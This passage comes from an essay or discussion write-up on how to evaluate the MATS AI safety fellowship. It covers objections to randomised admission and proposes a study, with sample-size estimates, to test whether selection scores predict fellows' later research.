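The method also can't measure the programme's effect on the strongest fellows. One person discussing the audit suggested that a single member of a cohort of 60 might account for half its impact. Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, said that a course of 15 exists mainly for its best three participants. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th doesn't show what the course did for the top-ranked one. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are the most likely to enter the field anyway, so the programme may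 make more difference to applicants near the cutoff.

She is probably right about whether they enter the field, but less clearly right about what they do there. A fellowship could still bring an outstanding person into the field a year earlier, or introduce them to a co-founder. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. That is one person's opinion about his own history, but this kind of effect matters most here, and a comparison at the cut-off would not detect it.

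### Kidd's objections and the replies

One commenter proposed that MATS go further and randomise entry among its best applicants for one round. Kidd thought MATS would learn something from this, but not enough to justify doing it. Mentors choose the fellows, and because they are volunteers, MATS can't make them take someone they don't want. He thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, so pairing a mentor with a weaker fellow wastes the mentor's time, which is harder to replace. The outcomes he cares about, such as new organisations and research that defines a field, take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also expects AI to be as capable as people within a few years, which would make each cohort especially important.

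Thomas-Walters replied that urgency favours her retrospective version, because it requires no mentor to take anyone and weakens no cohort. The delay also matters less, since about a year and a half has already passed for people who applied for summer 2025. She added that Kidd's own aim for MATS, getting people into the field sooner, is easy to compare between applicants on either side of the line by measuring their time to a first job.

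The commenter who wanted randomisation distrusted retrospective studies because a programme could analyse its own data and publish only a flattering result. Another participant recommended the usual remedy, which is to publish the outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and to have the outcomes classified by someone who doesn't know who was admitted.

Kidd's objection about the losses from a lottery is strong if the lottery covers the top applicants, but weak if it covers only those near the cut-off. In the earlier example, filling half the places by lot barely lowered the cohort's average. The loss would be larger if mentors can rank applicants near the cut-off much better than the example assumes, but nobody has shown that they can. Kidd also listed things that would make a study worthwhile, including early measures of impact, such as an expert panel's rating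 of fellows' final research, and evidence that MATS could quickly improve a poor selection process.

### A study that would test selection itself

To learn whether selection finds the best people, a programme has to know what happened to people across the whole range of scores, including those it turned down. It could do this without overruling its mentors:

1. Before admissions begin, the programme publishes the outcomes it will measure and how it will analyse them. It then keeps every judge's score for every applicant, including the mentors' rankings.
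2. It admits the clear choices as usual. For the last place in a stream, each mentor who agrees to take part names two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and a draw decides between them.
3. It follows the fellows, the people who lost a draw and a random sample of the other rejected applicants for at least two years.
4. Experts from different approaches rate each person's best piece of work without knowing the author, the scores or who was admitted. Anyone who produced nothing gets the lowest rating, because leaving them out would restrict the range again.

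The draws would show how much the fellowship helps borderline applicants. The rejected applicants would show whether the scores predict later work among people the fellowship did not help. Subtracting the estimated benefit from the fellows' results would then make them comparable with the rejected applicants' results, although this assumes the strongest fellows gain as much as the borderline ones.

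A study testing whether selection scores predict later work would need about 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. This assumes that one expert rates each person, with a reliability of 0.3. With four experts per person, the study would need about 310 people. At half an hour per rating, the experts would spend 620 hours, as much time as mentoring 50 fellows for 12 weeks. Paying each of the 310 people $50 to report what they had been doing, a sum one commenter suggested, would cost less than one fellow's stipend.

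The draws would take longer to produce useful results. Detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation requires about 100 pairs, so with 30 mentors taking part in each cohort, the programme would need three or four cohorts.

A sample of 310 would contain only about three people from the true top 1%, too few to show whether selectors recognise them. To test this, programmes would have to keep applications, with permission, for ten years or more. They could then look up the scores of applicants whose work turned out to matter, including those no programme had admitted.
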